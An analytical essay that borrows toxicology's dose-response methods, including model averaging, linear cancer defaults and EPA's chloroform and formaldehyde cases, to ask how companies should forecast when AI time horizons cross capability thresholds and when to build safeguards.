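EFSA replied that nobody knows the true curve, so a more varied set of curves is more likely to include one close to it. If the data favoured one assumption about how animals vary, the weights would shift towards it. The meeting's chair, a US government statistician, also favoured more curve shapes. The two institutions didn't resolve the disagreement, but they approved the minutes in June 2024 and agreed to keep talking.

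EFSA's argument is strong when there are enough data to reduce a bad model's weight. When there aren't, a bad model keeps most of its initial weight, so RIVM's demand for a reason to include each model becomes more important.

### How often averaged bounds hold

A 95% lower bound should be below the true benchmark dose 95% of the time. Researchers can't check this on real chemicals, whose true dose is unknown, so they simulate experiments from a curve they have chosen. *bmd*, a paper on a statistics package, cites earlier research showing that bounds from a single best-fitting curve can be above the true dose too often, because they ignore the uncertainty in choosing the curve.

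Yoshii, Nishiura and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation-based assessment of model selection criteria*, tested this with three chemicals. For each, they treated the best-fitting curve as the truth and simulated 1,000 experiments with the same doses and group sizes as the original study. They fitted nine curves to each simulated experiment and recorded how often each method's BMDL was below the true benchmark dose.

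| Chemical | Animals per dose | Best-fitting curve | Average of all nine | Average of best three | Lowest BMDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-aminoanthraquinone | 13 | 88.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 2-ethylhexyl vinyl ether | 6 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Acrylamide | 48 | 89.0% | 98.2% | 93.9% | 99.9% |

For two of the chemicals, averaging fixed most of the problem with choosing a single curve. With six animals per dose, averaging didn't help at all, and a third of the averaged bounds were too high.

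The lowest BMDL was almost always on the safe side, but often far too low. For the chemical with six animals per dose, the correct bound was 24.7. Judging by the errors that Yoshii and colleagues report, the lowest BMDL typically missed it by about 21, and the average of the best three curves by about 9. They recommend averaging the best three if regulators want one rule for all cases, because that method never gave the worst result.

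Aerts, Kremer and colleagues (2026), in *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination*, compared EFSA's Bayesian model averaging with the older averaging method in PROAST. They helped build the Bayesian tool and two of them work at EFSA, so this isn't an independent test. In one simulation, based on a study of bisphenol A with six doses and eight animals per dose, they generated 1,000 datasets and dropped 353 that showed no effect of dose. In the remaining datasets, the Bayesian lower bound was below the true benchmark dose 90% of the time, and the PROAST lower bound was below it 96% of the time.

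PROAST scored better and its bounds were almost always on the safe side, but many were so low that they were useless for setting a limit. The upper end of its interval was typically 267 times the lower end, compared with 10 times for the Bayesian method. EFSA suggests that assessors reconsider using a BMDL if this ratio is above 50. By that test, 83% of the Bayesian results and 3% of PROAST's were usable.

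Two more simulations by Aerts and colleagues are closer to the AI problem, because the true benchmark dose was well below the lowest dose tested. Each had four dose groups of 20 animals. In the first, the true dose was about 26 times lower than the lowest tested dose, and both methods' bounds were below the true dose every time. In the second, it was about 11 times lower, but the true curve rose very steeply just above zero. The Bayesian bound was below the true dose only 77% of the time, and PROAST's only 73%. Both methods had the true curve among their candidates only in the second simulation, so including the right curve doesn't guarantee a reliable bound outside the range of the data.

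### Weights outside the data

Curves get more weight for fitting the observations, but the observations provide little information about how the curves behave far away. More and colleagues show this with noiseless data from a known curve. Over a narrow range of doses, they can adjust the other curves to match it closely. As the range widens, the curves diverge and the correct one is more likely to get the most weight. A forecaster usually has data from only a narrow range and wants to predict what happens over a wider one.

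When the data contain little information about a quantity, its estimate depends mostly on the prior. In one of EFSA's examples, body weight falls as the dose rises, but the tested doses stop before the fall levels off, so the estimate of where it would level off stays close to the prior. The LessWrong analyst's date for an infinite time horizon stayed near its prior for the same reason.

Making the prior vague doesn't remove its influence. Aerts and colleagues cite research showing that a flat prior on a curve's parameters can strongly favour some shapes over others. For example, a prior that treats all rates of acceleration from 0% to 20% per doubling as equally likely rules out slowing growth and gives a 50% probability to acceleration above 10%.

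The choice of curves also acts as a prior, since an omitted curve gets zero weight and a curve included twice gets double weight. In EPA's worked example, the curve shared by the multistage, gamma and Weibull models has 27% of the weight. Counting it as three models would give it 52% and raise the average BMDL from 4.9 to 5.6 without any new evidence.

Near-duplicate curves have almost the same effect. EFSA's *Update of the risk assessment on 3‐monochloropropane diol*, on a contaminant in food, averaged nine models. Two of them, the logistic and the probit, are S-curves of nearly the same shape, and their BMDLs were 1.74 and 1.67. The other reported BMDLs were all below 0.6. The two S-curves together got 39% of the weight, but would have got about 24% if EFSA had counted them as one.

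The logistic and probit curves scored well partly because they have only two parameters, while the others have three. But EFSA's 2017 guidance says that both usually fit badly when a study has more doses than normal. They had the highest weights here because the study had too few doses to reveal the poor fit.

More and colleagues advise including varied curves rather than adding many similar ones. An analyst could also divide the prior probability equally among families of curves, then equally among the curves in each family. Someone would still have to decide which curves belong to the same family.

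### An averaged crossing date

The same method can produce an averaged date for a time horizon of one month. The LessWrong reanalysis gives a mean date and a 95% interval for each of its three rising curves. If each distribution is roughly normal, its standard deviation is the width of the interval divided by 3.92. That makes 3.6 months for the linear curve, 4.8 for the quadratic and 5.1 for the power law. The averaged probability of crossing by date t is

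P(t) = Σ wᵢ × Φ((t − mᵢ)/sᵢ)

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation for curve i, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The saturating curve adds almost nothing to the sum but still takes up weight.

| Weights | 5% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% quadratic, 5% on each other rising curve | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| Equal on the three rising curves | April 2027 | March 2028 |
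| Equal on all four curves | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 90% linear, 5% on each other rising curve | November 2027 | August 2028 |

The normal approximation makes the earliest dates slightly too early, because the published intervals extend further towards later dates than towards earlier ones. Allowing for this would make the equal-weight 5% dates about a month later.

Adding the saturating curve at equal weight gives it a quarter of the probability, but delays the 5% date by only about a month. The median moves by three months, and the chance of crossing no longer reaches 80% by any date. A possible plateau therefore matters much more for estimating when the threshold will probably be crossed than for guarding against an early crossing.

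The weight on the fast curves, the quadratic and the power law, matters far more to the early date. The linear curve gives almost no chance of a crossing before late 2027, so until then the probability comes almost entirely from the fast curves. If their combined weight is w, the overall average reaches 5% when their own weighted average reaches 5%/w. With equal weights on the three rising curves, w is two-thirds, and the fast curves need to reach only 7.5%. When w is 10%, they need to reach about 50%, which happens around the middle of their range. If w is below 5%, they can't produce a 5% chance on their own at any date.

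Adding near-duplicate curves can move this date in either direction. If an analyst added ten slight variations on the linear curve and weighted all the curves equally, the 5% date would move from April to September 2027. Under EPA's lowest-bound rule, an extra curve can only make the result more cautious. An average is therefore easier to manipulate, and a developer that wanted more time could get it by adding plausible slow curves.

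How much these differences matter depends on the lead time and the probability a company will tolerate. A company that needs a year to build safeguards and wants them ready by the 5% date should have started in April 2026 if the curves are weighted equally, or in November 2026 if the linear curve gets 90% of the weight. The two forecasters would have given this company different advice in the summer of 2026, but in December 2026 they would give it the same advice because both dates have passed.

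### Why fit can't set these weights

Letting the data choose the weights would seem to settle the matter. The largest gap between the analyst's predictive scores was about 6 points. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so a direct conversion to odds gives e⁶, or about 400 to 1. (In AIC terms this would be a gap of 12 points, because the AIC doubles the log-likelihood.)

Yet the analyst treated the scores as tied. Each score is estimated from a limited set of tasks and models, so the difference between two scores has a standard error. Exponentiating the best estimate of that difference turns a weak preference into near-certainty. If the standard error were 5 points, a gap one standard error smaller would be 1 point, with odds of about 3 to 1, while a gap one standard error larger would be 11 points, with odds of about 60,000 to 1.

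If the analyst converted the scores directly into weights, a 6-point lead for the quadratic would put the 5% date at about March 2027, and the same lead for the linear curve would put it about a year later, in March 2028. The full record gives a smaller gap of about 3 points, at which the odds would be only about 20 to 1.

### Weights set by judgement

When fit to the data doesn't settle which curve to use, forecasters have to use their own judgement. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a timelines forecast alongside its scenario *AI 2027*. One of the forecast's methods extended METR's time horizons by simulating many possible futures. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth and to superexponential growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. They gave about a tenth of the weight to slowing growth, in which each doubling took longer.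 They based these weights on their beliefs, not on how well each curve fitted METR's data.

The best-known criticism came two months later from a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. In the earlier toy example, if the starting horizon were one second instead of 16 hours, the superexponential curve would take 38 months instead of 31 to reach 250,000 hours, and the exponential curve would take 119 months instead of 56. A forecast that gives this superexponential curve a large weight therefore depends surprisingly little on what AI can do today.

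Another objection was that the curve didn't match METR's earlier measurements when titotal extended it backwards. A Bayesian average that used the whole record would have given the curve less weight because of the mismatch. titotal also drew several other curves through the data, each with a plausible story behind it, and their implications for the future were very different.

These objections are strong against that curve but weaker against superexponential growth in general. A poor fit to past data doesn't refute the forecasters' expectation that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Growth could be close to exponential for years and speed up later. Doubling times have also shortened since titotal wrote, though this doesn't show that each doubling will be 10% faster than the last.

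The group's later AI Futures Model replaces the fixed 10% with a parameter for how much more or less effort each doubling takes than the last. Putting a probability distribution on that parameter amounts to averaging over a continuous range of curves. This avoids giving a large weight to one arbitrary rate of acceleration, but the forecasters still have to choose the distribution, and the predicted dates are very sensitive to that choice.

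## Default curves that err on the side of caution

Forecasters who average several curves must choose the weights themselves, and two reasonable forecasters can choose differently. Regulators of cancer-causing chemicals limited that freedom by agreeing in advance on one default curve shape, which assessors use for every chemical unless evidence justifies another.

### Why carcinogens have a default

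The strictest rule for carcinogens needs no curve. The Delaney clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958, forbids any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. *Technologies for Determining Cancer Risks From the Environment*, a 1981 report to Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, describes how the clause met public opposition when saccharin was found to cause bladder cancer in rats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already banned another sweetener, cyclamate, in 1969, so banning saccharin too would have left no calorie-free sweetener on the US market. Congress postponed the ban after receiving a large amount of mail from objectors.

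An agency that weighs a sweetener's benefits against the cancers it may cause needs an accurate curve, while one that bans every carcinogen, or only ranks them, can manage without it. The rats had eaten far more saccharin than people do, so the estimate of human cases depended on how fast risk falls with dose. In 1978 the National Research Council found that predictions at low doses could differ by a factor of a million depending on the method of extrapolation, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Limitations to Extrapolating Data on Cancer Risk from Animals to Humans*.

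The data could seldom narrow down the choice of curve. The Office of Technology Assessment compares three curves that all give a 50% risk at dose 1. In one of them, the one-hit model, a single event is enough to start a tumour, so risk is nearly proportional to dose at low doses.

| Dose | One-hit | Log-logistic | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 1/16 | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| 1/100 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
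| 1/1,000 | 0.07% | 0.026% | 0.00035% |
| 1/10,000 | 0.007% | 0.0016% | 0.0000001% |

No experiment of practical size could tell these curves apart at a dose of 1/16 or above. At 1/10,000, the highest estimate is 70,000 times the lowest. Real data were usually much sparser than this comparison assumes. The standard cancer test had only two doses, and the higher one sometimes killed animals before they could develop tumours. In those cases only one usable point remained, which left little choice but to assume that risk is proportional to dose.

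EPA's cancer assessors admitted in 1980 that there was "no really solid scientific basis for any mathematical extrapolation model" at very low doses. Their choice of a curve that approaches zero in a straight line, with no dose assumed harmless, was therefore a policy to protect public health. The National Academies' *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment*, part of an influential 1983 study, gave such policies a general form. An inference guideline is a choice among options that an agency makes once for all substances, in advance, so that nobody can pick the curve after seeing the result. EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) still sets defaults in advance, but assessors must first examine the available evidence and use a default only where it is missing or inadequate.

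### A study of 24,000 mice

US government scientists tried to measure lower risks directly. A laboratory run jointly by the FDA and EPA designed an experiment called ED01 ("effective dose, 1%") to find the dose that gives 1% of animals tumours. The experiment used 24,192 female mice, according to Gad and Weil (1988) in *Carcinogenesis and Risk Assessment*. The mice ate food containing 2-AAF, a chemical that causes liver and bladder tumours by unrelated mechanisms. The lowest dose was 30 parts per million (ppm), and the main results cover mice exposed for 21.5 to 28.5 months.

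Liver tumours rose almost in proportion to dose, with no sign of a no-effect dose, but bladder tumours were rare up to 60 ppm and then increased steeply. On an ordinary graph, the chemical seemed harmless to the bladder below 60 ppm. When the statistician David Gaylor magnified the vertical scale a hundred times, he found that bladder tumours increased with dose there too. The rates below 60 ppm were all under 1%, or an average of less than half an animal with a tumour in a normal test group of 50.

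Even this study left the shape of the curve at lower doses uncertain. Another analyst, Carlborg, fitted the liver data with the one-hit model and with a Weibull curve, which replaces the dose d with a power of it, dᵏ. The Weibull curve fitted better overall, although the one-hit model fitted the three lowest doses well. The two curves gave doses for a one-in-a-million liver cancer risk that differed a hundredfold. Mild curvature is enough to produce such a gap. If two curves both give a 10% risk at the same dose, and risk is proportional to d on one and to about d^1.7 on the other, their one-in-a-million doses differ a hundredfold. Gaylor replied that several curves fitted about equally well and that fit could not single out the Weibull.

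### From a bounded slope to a straight line

EPA drew a simple straight line from the lowest positive data point to zero until the summer of 1980. It then adopted a model by Kenny Crump, the statistician who later proposed the benchmark dose. The multistage model pictures cancer as the end of a series of changes in a cell, and its formula is

P(d) = 1 − exp[−(q₀ + q₁d + q₂d² + … + qₖdᵏ)]

where none of the q's can be negative. The first, q₀, sets the background rate of tumours. The extra risk is

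extra risk = 1 − exp[−(q₁d + q₂d² + … + qₖdᵏ)]

At very low doses, d² and the higher powers become negligible, and the extra risk is close to q₁d. The best estimate of q₁ is often zero, however, in which case the predicted risk falls with the square of the dose or faster. In the "linearized" version, assessors replace the best estimate with q₁*, the upper 95% confidence limit on q₁. Their estimate of the greatest plausible risk at a low dose is then

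extra risk ≤ q₁* × d

The upper limit largely overrides the shape of the fitted curve. Suppose an experiment tests 50 animals at each of doses 0, 5 and 10, and the results match the quadratic curve from the first chemical example, with risks of 0%, 2.5% and 10%. The best estimate of q₁ is zero, but its upper limit, q₁*, is about 0.015, because a straight line through zero would fit nearly as well and the data don't rule it out. The one-in-a-million dose is about 0.032 on the best-fitting curve but about 0.00007 using the upper limit, over 400 times lower. This is why EPA found that results from the new model were "not markedly different" from those of the old straight line.

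The 2005 guidelines use a simpler method, a straight line from the point of departure to zero. The slope of the line is

slope = benchmark response / BMDL

If the BMDL for 10% extra risk is 5 mg per kg of body weight per day, the slope is 0.1/5, or 0.02. A one-in-a-million risk then corresponds to a dose of 0.000001/0.02, or 0.00005 mg/kg per day. For an adult weighing 70 kg, that is 0.0035 mg a day.

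The two methods give almost the same answer when the curve is already close to straight. In EPA's worked example, the multistage curve has a BMDL of 6.9. The line from that point has a slope of 0.0145, and q₁* is about 0.0153. The main advantage of the simpler method is that assessors don't have to trust a fitted curve where there are no observations.

The straight line gives a far stricter limit than the method used for most other harms. That method would divide a BMDL of 5 mg/kg per day by two uncertainty factors of 10, giving a limit of 0.05 mg/kg per day. This is a thousand times the dose at which the line predicts a one-in-a-million risk. At 0.05 mg/kg per day, the line predicts a risk of one in a thousand.

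### Why the line is cautious

The line is a chord, a straight line joining two points on a curve. If the true curve bends upward between zero and the point of departure, it lies below the chord everywhere in between. In symbols, if f is the extra risk, D is the point of departure and λ is any fraction between 0 and 1, then

f(λD) ≤ λ × f(D)

If the true dose-response curve bends upward, a tenth of the dose carries at most a tenth of the risk, so drawing a straight line down to zero errs on the side of caution. For example, a quadratic curve that reaches 10% at a dose of 5 gives a risk of 0.1% at a dose of 0.5, where the line gives 1%. Starting the line from the BMDL (the lower confidence limit on the benchmark dose) instead of the best estimate makes it steeper, and therefore more cautious.

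This argument relies on knowing the extra risk at both ends of the chord. At zero dose it is zero by definition, and at the point of departure the experiment measures it, within sampling error. The regulator then needs to know only which way the curve bends between those two points.

Other curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, so the risk at low doses is above the chord. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that this could happen if some people are much more sensitive than others. If a dose of 0.1 gave cancer to all of the most sensitive 5% of people, the risk at that dose would be at least 5%, but the line in the example gives 0.2%. Laboratory animals are too inbred to reveal such a group. The National Academies add that a line based on a single-dose study can also underestimate the risk at lower doses if the dose studied is so high that increasing it would cause no more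 tumours.

More often, critics have complained that the line is too cautious. Their best example is a later saccharin study designed to measure the dose-response curve. Reason's *Sweet Truth* (1984) reports that the results implied a dose 100 times lower would carry a risk a million times lower, so risk falls with the cube of the dose. On such a curve, reducing a 10% risk to one in a million takes a 46-fold cut in dose instead of a 100,000-fold one, so a straight-line limit would be about 2,000 times too strict. Reason is an opinion magazine arguing against the FDA, but later reviewers went further. According to OEHHA, California's environmental health agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in 1999 that saccharin causes tumours in rats through a mechanism that doesn't apply to people, because rat urine has a different composition.

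Industry representatives also objected to putting the caution inside the estimate. They wanted assessors to give their best estimate of the risk and then add any safety factor where everyone could see it. The National Academies committee was also concerned that EPA chose the most cautious option at each extrapolation, from high doses to low ones, from animals to people, and from one route of exposure to another. The committee thought the resulting risk estimates could be wrong by five or six orders of magnitude, while estimates of a pesticide's benefits were accurate to within one. It advised EPA to abandon or greatly modify these calculations.

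Comparisons with human data are a weak check on the line. They used similar lifetime doses per kilogram in animals and people, so they test extrapolation from animals to people much more than extrapolation from high doses to low ones. For three of six chemicals, the tumour rates in people were about what animal studies predicted. For the other three, the animal studies overestimated the human rate by factors of roughly 10, 50 and 500.

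### Chemicals that add to an existing process

The chord argument gives an upper limit on risk but doesn't explain why risk should be proportional to dose. Crump and colleagues offered a reason in 1976. About a quarter of Americans developed cancer anyway, so the processes that cause it were already under way. If a new chemical adds to one of those processes, it acts like a small increase in a dose people already receive.

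Let F(x) be the risk from a total dose x, and let b be the background, expressed as an equivalent dose of the chemical. Adding a dose d increases the risk by

F(b + d) − F(b) ≈ F′(b) × d

where F′(b) is the slope of the curve at the background dose. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance, so for small d the increase is proportional to d, whatever shape the curve has at high doses. Even a no-effect dose would make no difference if the background had already carried people past it.

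If the background is equivalent to a dose of 1, then on the earlier quadratic curve, with a risk of 0.001x², a further dose d adds a risk of 0.002d + 0.001d². The dose that adds a one-in-a-million risk is then about 0.0005, compared with 0.032 without the background, which is about 63 times higher. The straight line from dose 10 is still more cautious. The added risk at that dose is 12%, so the line's one-in-a-million dose is about 0.00008. Additivity makes the added risk nearly proportional to dose at low doses, but with a shallower slope than the straight line's.

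The argument fails if the chemical causes cancer by a mechanism separate from those behind background cancers. Suppose a person's background chance of cancer is P₀ and the chemical independently causes cancer with probability f(d) at dose d. The total risk is 1 − (1 − P₀)(1 − f(d)), and the extra risk, (total risk − P₀)/(1 − P₀), is exactly f(d), whatever the background. So if f has a no-effect dose, the extra risk does too. Saccharin in rats may be an example, if the tumours require a condition of the urine that arises only at high doses.

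Defenders of a no-effect dose also point to the body's ability to break down chemicals and repair DNA, which high doses can overwhelm. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that these defences would have to work instantly and completely to stop every molecule, and that small amounts of many other substances might already be using some of their capacity. The second objection is a version of the additivity argument.

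Scientists disagree more about how far the argument extends beyond cancer. After a 2007 workshop, some proposed using straight lines as the general default for other harms too. In *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Noncancer Responses Is Not Generally Appropriate*, Rhomberg (2009) objected that this would overturn decades of practice based on a cursory summary of the arguments, and that cancer differs fundamentally from other harms. Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011) expanded the reply into a longer review, *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, which discusses additivity to background among other arguments. One of its ten contributors worked for Dow Chemical and several for consultancies, but the objection about independent mechanisms is sound regardless of these affiliations.

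Additivity also applies to AI, with a model's capability as the dose and harm as the response. Cyberattacks already happen without AI. In the earlier example, a four-stage attack succeeds about 6% of the time, and each percentage point that AI adds to the chance of success at every stage raises that figure by about half a point, so even slight assistance does some harm. If attackers had no chance at any stage without AI, raising each chance to 1% would let them succeed only once in a hundred million attempts. A roughly proportional default therefore makes sense for harms that already occur, but much less sense for entirely new ones, and it doesn't give a date in either case.

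### A straight line into the future

A forecast of when a capability will cross a threshold has to extend a line past the latest measured model, because nobody has measured next year's models. If the true curve bends upward, a straight line through two points on it overestimates the values between them but underestimates the values after the second.

The toy superexponential curve from the first section shows the reversal. It puts the time horizon at 2.8 hours a year ago and 16 hours today. A straight line through those two points on a logarithmic scale, which is an exponential, gives about 2.5 doublings a year. The line gives 6.8 hours for six months ago and the curve gives 6.4, so the line is slightly too high. But the line takes about 27 months to reach 730 hours, a calendar month, while the curve takes under 18. A company that adopted the straight line as its cautious default would therefore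 expect the month-long horizon about nine months too late.

A forecaster also has to choose the scale on which the line is straight. Toxicologists plot risk against dose, and the additivity argument gives them a reason to draw a straight line on that scale. On a linear scale of hours, a line through the same two points gains about 13 hours a year and reaches 730 hours in 54 years. That is what "assume a straight line" means if nobody specifies the scale, though few people would propose it as a default for AI.

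The linearized multistage model doesn't transfer either. As the dose falls towards zero, the higher powers in its formula fade away, and the data put a limit on the term that remains. In a forecast, the distance from the data grows instead. If

log h = a + bt + ct² + et³

then the highest power comes to dominate as t increases, and it is often the one that past data constrain least. An upper limit on e might be a small number that makes no visible difference to the record and still moves the crossing date by years.

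A forecaster also can't just take the fastest curve that fits. The toy superexponential curve becomes infinite after 40 months, but if each doubling took 50% less time than the last instead of 10% less, it would do so after 8. Even if a long record rules out such rapid acceleration in the past, progress could still accelerate that fast after the last measurement. So for any future date, some curve passes through every past point and crosses the threshold by then. In toxicology, a regulator who distrusts every dose-response curve still has a ceiling, because if harm rises with dose, the risk below the point of departure can't exceed the risk at it. The AI record provides no such ceiling, so a cautious default has to take its limit from somewhere else.

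### Defaults from outside the fit

One source for a limit is computing power. Data centres take a long time to build, so a company knows roughly how much computing power it will have a year from now. This is the nearest thing to a known point ahead of the forecast, but it is a point on the input side. To turn it into a limit on capability, the forecaster must also assume how fast algorithms will improve and how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes:

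doublings a year = log(C × A) / log K

Here C is the yearly growth in computing power, A is the yearly growth in how much algorithms achieve with a given amount of it, and K is the factor by which effective compute must grow for the horizon to double. If, to use invented numbers, C and A are both 4 and K is 2, effective compute grows 16-fold a year and the horizon doubles every 3 months. If AI systems speed up research so that A rises to 16, the horizon doubles every 2 months. C can be estimated more firmly, but the doubling time depends at least as much on A, which nobody can measure well in advance and which AI itself may change.

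A government or a group of companies could make C a real limit by capping it. Better algorithms would still get around the cap, as they have with the compute thresholds in current laws.

Another possible default is the fastest growth yet recorded. Using it requires a rule for what counts as a record, but no theory of AI progress. The rule matters because short comparisons are noisy. The jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 implied a doubling time of 2 months, or almost 5 without the tasks that METR had published. The more pairs of models a forecaster compares, the faster the fastest pair will look, even if real progress is steady. Requiring a record to last at least a year would reduce this problem. By that standard, the record is probably the recent doubling time of about 3.6 months.

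A sustained record can be broken, however. If a forecaster had used such a record as the default when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, the pace would have been a doubling every 7.6 months. The forecast would then have put 12-hour horizons around December 2027, but Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Even if its true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the 95% interval, the forecast would have been more than a year late.

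A safety factor of two, applied to the historical growth rate, would have helped by putting the forecast 12-hour crossing in the summer of 2025, about seven months before it happened. That factor is chosen in hindsight, because horizon growth roughly doubled its pace around 2024, and the next change could be larger. But a regulator could set a factor in advance and apply it to everyone, as toxicologists do with their factors of 10.

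The table compares these defaults on the one-month threshold. Each starts from a horizon of 40 hours in December 2026, about the working week reported for the best models in news coverage of METR's November update. From there, the horizon must double 2.1 times to reach 167 hours (a working month) and 4.2 times to reach 730 hours (a calendar month).

| Default | Doubling time | Months to 167 hours | Months to 730 hours | 730-hour date |
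|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 14 | 29 | May 2029 |
| Fastest sustained rate | 3.6 months | 7 | 15 | March 2028 |
| The same, each doubling 10% shorter | 3.6 months at first | 7 | 13 | December 2027 |
| Compute limit, 16-fold a year (invented) | 3 months | 6 | 13 | December 2027 |
| Compute limit, 64-fold a year (invented) | 2 months | 4 | 8 | August 2027 |
| Fastest jump between two models | 2 months | 4 | 8 | August 2027 |
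| Twice the fastest sustained rate | 1.8 months | 4 | 8 | July 2027 |

The long-run rate is included for comparison, since recent growth has been faster. The other defaults put the calendar-month crossing between July 2027 and March 2028, all later than March 2027, the earliest date from the quadratic curve in the LessWrong reanalysis. A crossing in March would require doubling about every three weeks from 40 hours in December. The reanalysis ended with models from late 2025, while a default that starts from the latest measurement accounts for what has happened since.

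The starting point is also uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the top of the interval was 5.5 times the best estimate. If today's best horizon were underestimated by the same factor, it would be 220 hours, and with a doubling time of 2 months the crossing would come in March 2027 instead of August. A cautious forecaster should therefore use both the upper end of the interval and a fast growth rate, though this stacks cautious assumptions, a practice the National Academies committee criticised at EPA.

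Whether the choice of default matters depends on the lead time. A company that needs 18 months to build its safeguards is already late under every default in the table except the long-run rate. One that needs 3 months can wait for now under all of them if it starts from 40 hours. A company that needs a year can wait until March 2027 under the fastest sustained rate, but should have started in July 2026 under twice that rate.

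Too much caution does less harm here than it can with chemicals. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a company that planned for twice that pace will have its safeguards ready about seven and a half months before models cross the threshold. For those months it carries the burden of safeguards it doesn't yet need, and if progress levels off below the threshold, it may never need them. With saccharin, the straight line could have put the acceptable dose thousands of times too low for as long as the rule was in force.

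## What evidence justifies leaving the default

The choice of default curve also determines who has to produce evidence. If regulators assume a straight line, the strict limit stays in place while the curve's shape is uncertain, and anyone who wants a looser limit must produce evidence for it. Under a permissive default, people would remain exposed during that uncertainty.

### The mode-of-action test

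EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines let assessors depart from the default straight line when they know enough about how a chemical causes cancer. EPA calls the series of steps that leads to a tumour the chemical's mode of action.

Assessors start with the test animals. They list the steps by which the chemical is thought to cause tumours, then check that each step comes before the tumours and happens at the doses that cause them. They also have to consider whether the chemical could be causing tumours in some other way. Next they ask whether the same steps could happen in people. For saccharin the answer was no, because its tumours depend on the composition of rat urine.

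Assessors then ask what the steps imply at low doses. If a chemical damages DNA directly, they keep the straight line. Some chemicals instead cause cancer only by killing cells, which makes the surviving cells multiply to replace them. A dose too low to kill cells should then cause no tumours, so EPA uses a reference dose or a margin of exposure. EPA does this only if the evidence supports the nonlinear mode of action and gives no sign of a linear one; a curve that fits the tumour data better is not enough.

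In 1983, 1994 and 2009, the National Research Council considered how regulators should use defaults. The 1983 report proposed inference guidelines partly to keep the science separate from decisions about what to do with it. Its committee wanted assessors to be able to depart from a default when evidence on a particular chemical justified it, but set no standard for how much evidence was enough.

The 1994 committee told EPA to keep its defaults, explain the reasons for each, and publish criteria for departing from them. Its members couldn't agree on the criteria. One argued for keeping a cautious default until there was persuasive evidence against it, while two others wanted assessors to use the best-supported science even if it was less cautious. The 2009 committee proposed replacing a default only if an alternative is clearly superior, meaning clearly more plausible. It also warned about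 unstated defaults, such as treating a chemical with no data as if it carried no risk. Safeguard plans can contain them too. A company that never discusses the curve's shape is probably assuming that AI progress will continue at its past pace.

### Chloroform

Disinfecting drinking water with chlorine produces chloroform. For each contaminant, EPA sets a health goal at a level where it expects no harm, then an enforceable limit as close to that goal as feasible. In 1994, EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform because the chemical caused tumours in rodents and nobody had established how.

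Researchers published more than 30 toxicological studies of chloroform over the next few years, according to EPA (1998). In a project that EPA co-sponsored, ten scientists from universities, industry and government reviewed the evidence and concluded that chloroform was unlikely to cause cancer below a certain range of doses. EPA agreed that chloroform causes cancer by killing cells, and in March 1998 it proposed a goal of 300 parts per billion (ppb). Critics replied that the evidence on DNA damage was mixed and that chloroform occurs in water alongside chemicals that do cause mutations. EPA rejected these objections on technical grounds, but in December it set the goal at zero. It called this an interim decision until its Science Advisory Board could review the question.

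A trade association of chlorine manufacturers sued. In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter, the appeals court based its decision on a law that requires EPA to use the best available science. EPA argued that it needed more time to consult. The judges answered that later evidence could always contradict what is known now, so that possibility can't excuse an agency from acting on its own findings. EPA also said it was unsure how much of people's chloroform exposure comes from drinking water, which put the right goal between 70 and 300 ppb. The court said this uncertainty could justify choosing 70, but not a number outside the range.

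| Date | Health goal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 (proposed) | 0 | Linear default |
| March 1998 (proposed) | 300 ppb | Liver damage in dogs, with 80% of exposure from drinking water |
| December 1998 | 0 | Linear default, as an interim decision |
| May 2000 | None | Court order |
| January 2006 | 70 ppb | Nonlinear curve, with 20% of exposure from drinking water |

The final goal, in EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2006), comes from a reference dose of 0.01 mg/kg per day, for a 70 kg adult who drinks 2 litres of water a day:

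goal = (0.01 × 70 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.07 mg/L, or 70 ppb

The drop from 300 to 70 came from using 0.2 instead of 0.8 for the share of exposure, not from the curve. A related chemical, bromodichloromethane, kept its goal of zero because nobody had established its mode of action.

Changing the goal made no difference to utilities, because the enforceable limit, which covers chloroform and three related chemicals together, was 80 ppb in both the 1998 and the 2006 rules. The goal mattered more for polluted land, where EPA had set clean-up levels for chloroform as low as 6 ppb by assuming that any dose carries some risk. On that assumption, 6 ppb gives a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, so the 70 ppb goal would give about 12 in a million. If EPA was wrong to stop assuming a straight line for chloroform, the mistake was fairly small.

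People who say that defaults outlast the evidence can cite chloroform. EPA accepted the nonlinear science in March 1998 but did not adopt a goal based on it until almost eight years later, after losing a lawsuit.

### Formaldehyde

Formaldehyde is a harder case because it seems to cause cancer in more than one way. Among rats that breathed it, none developed nasal tumours at 2 parts per million (ppm), but many did at 10 ppm and above, where it kills cells in the nose. This pattern resembles chloroform's. But formaldehyde also reacts directly with DNA, and studies of exposed workers link it to leukaemia as well as to cancers of the nose and throat.

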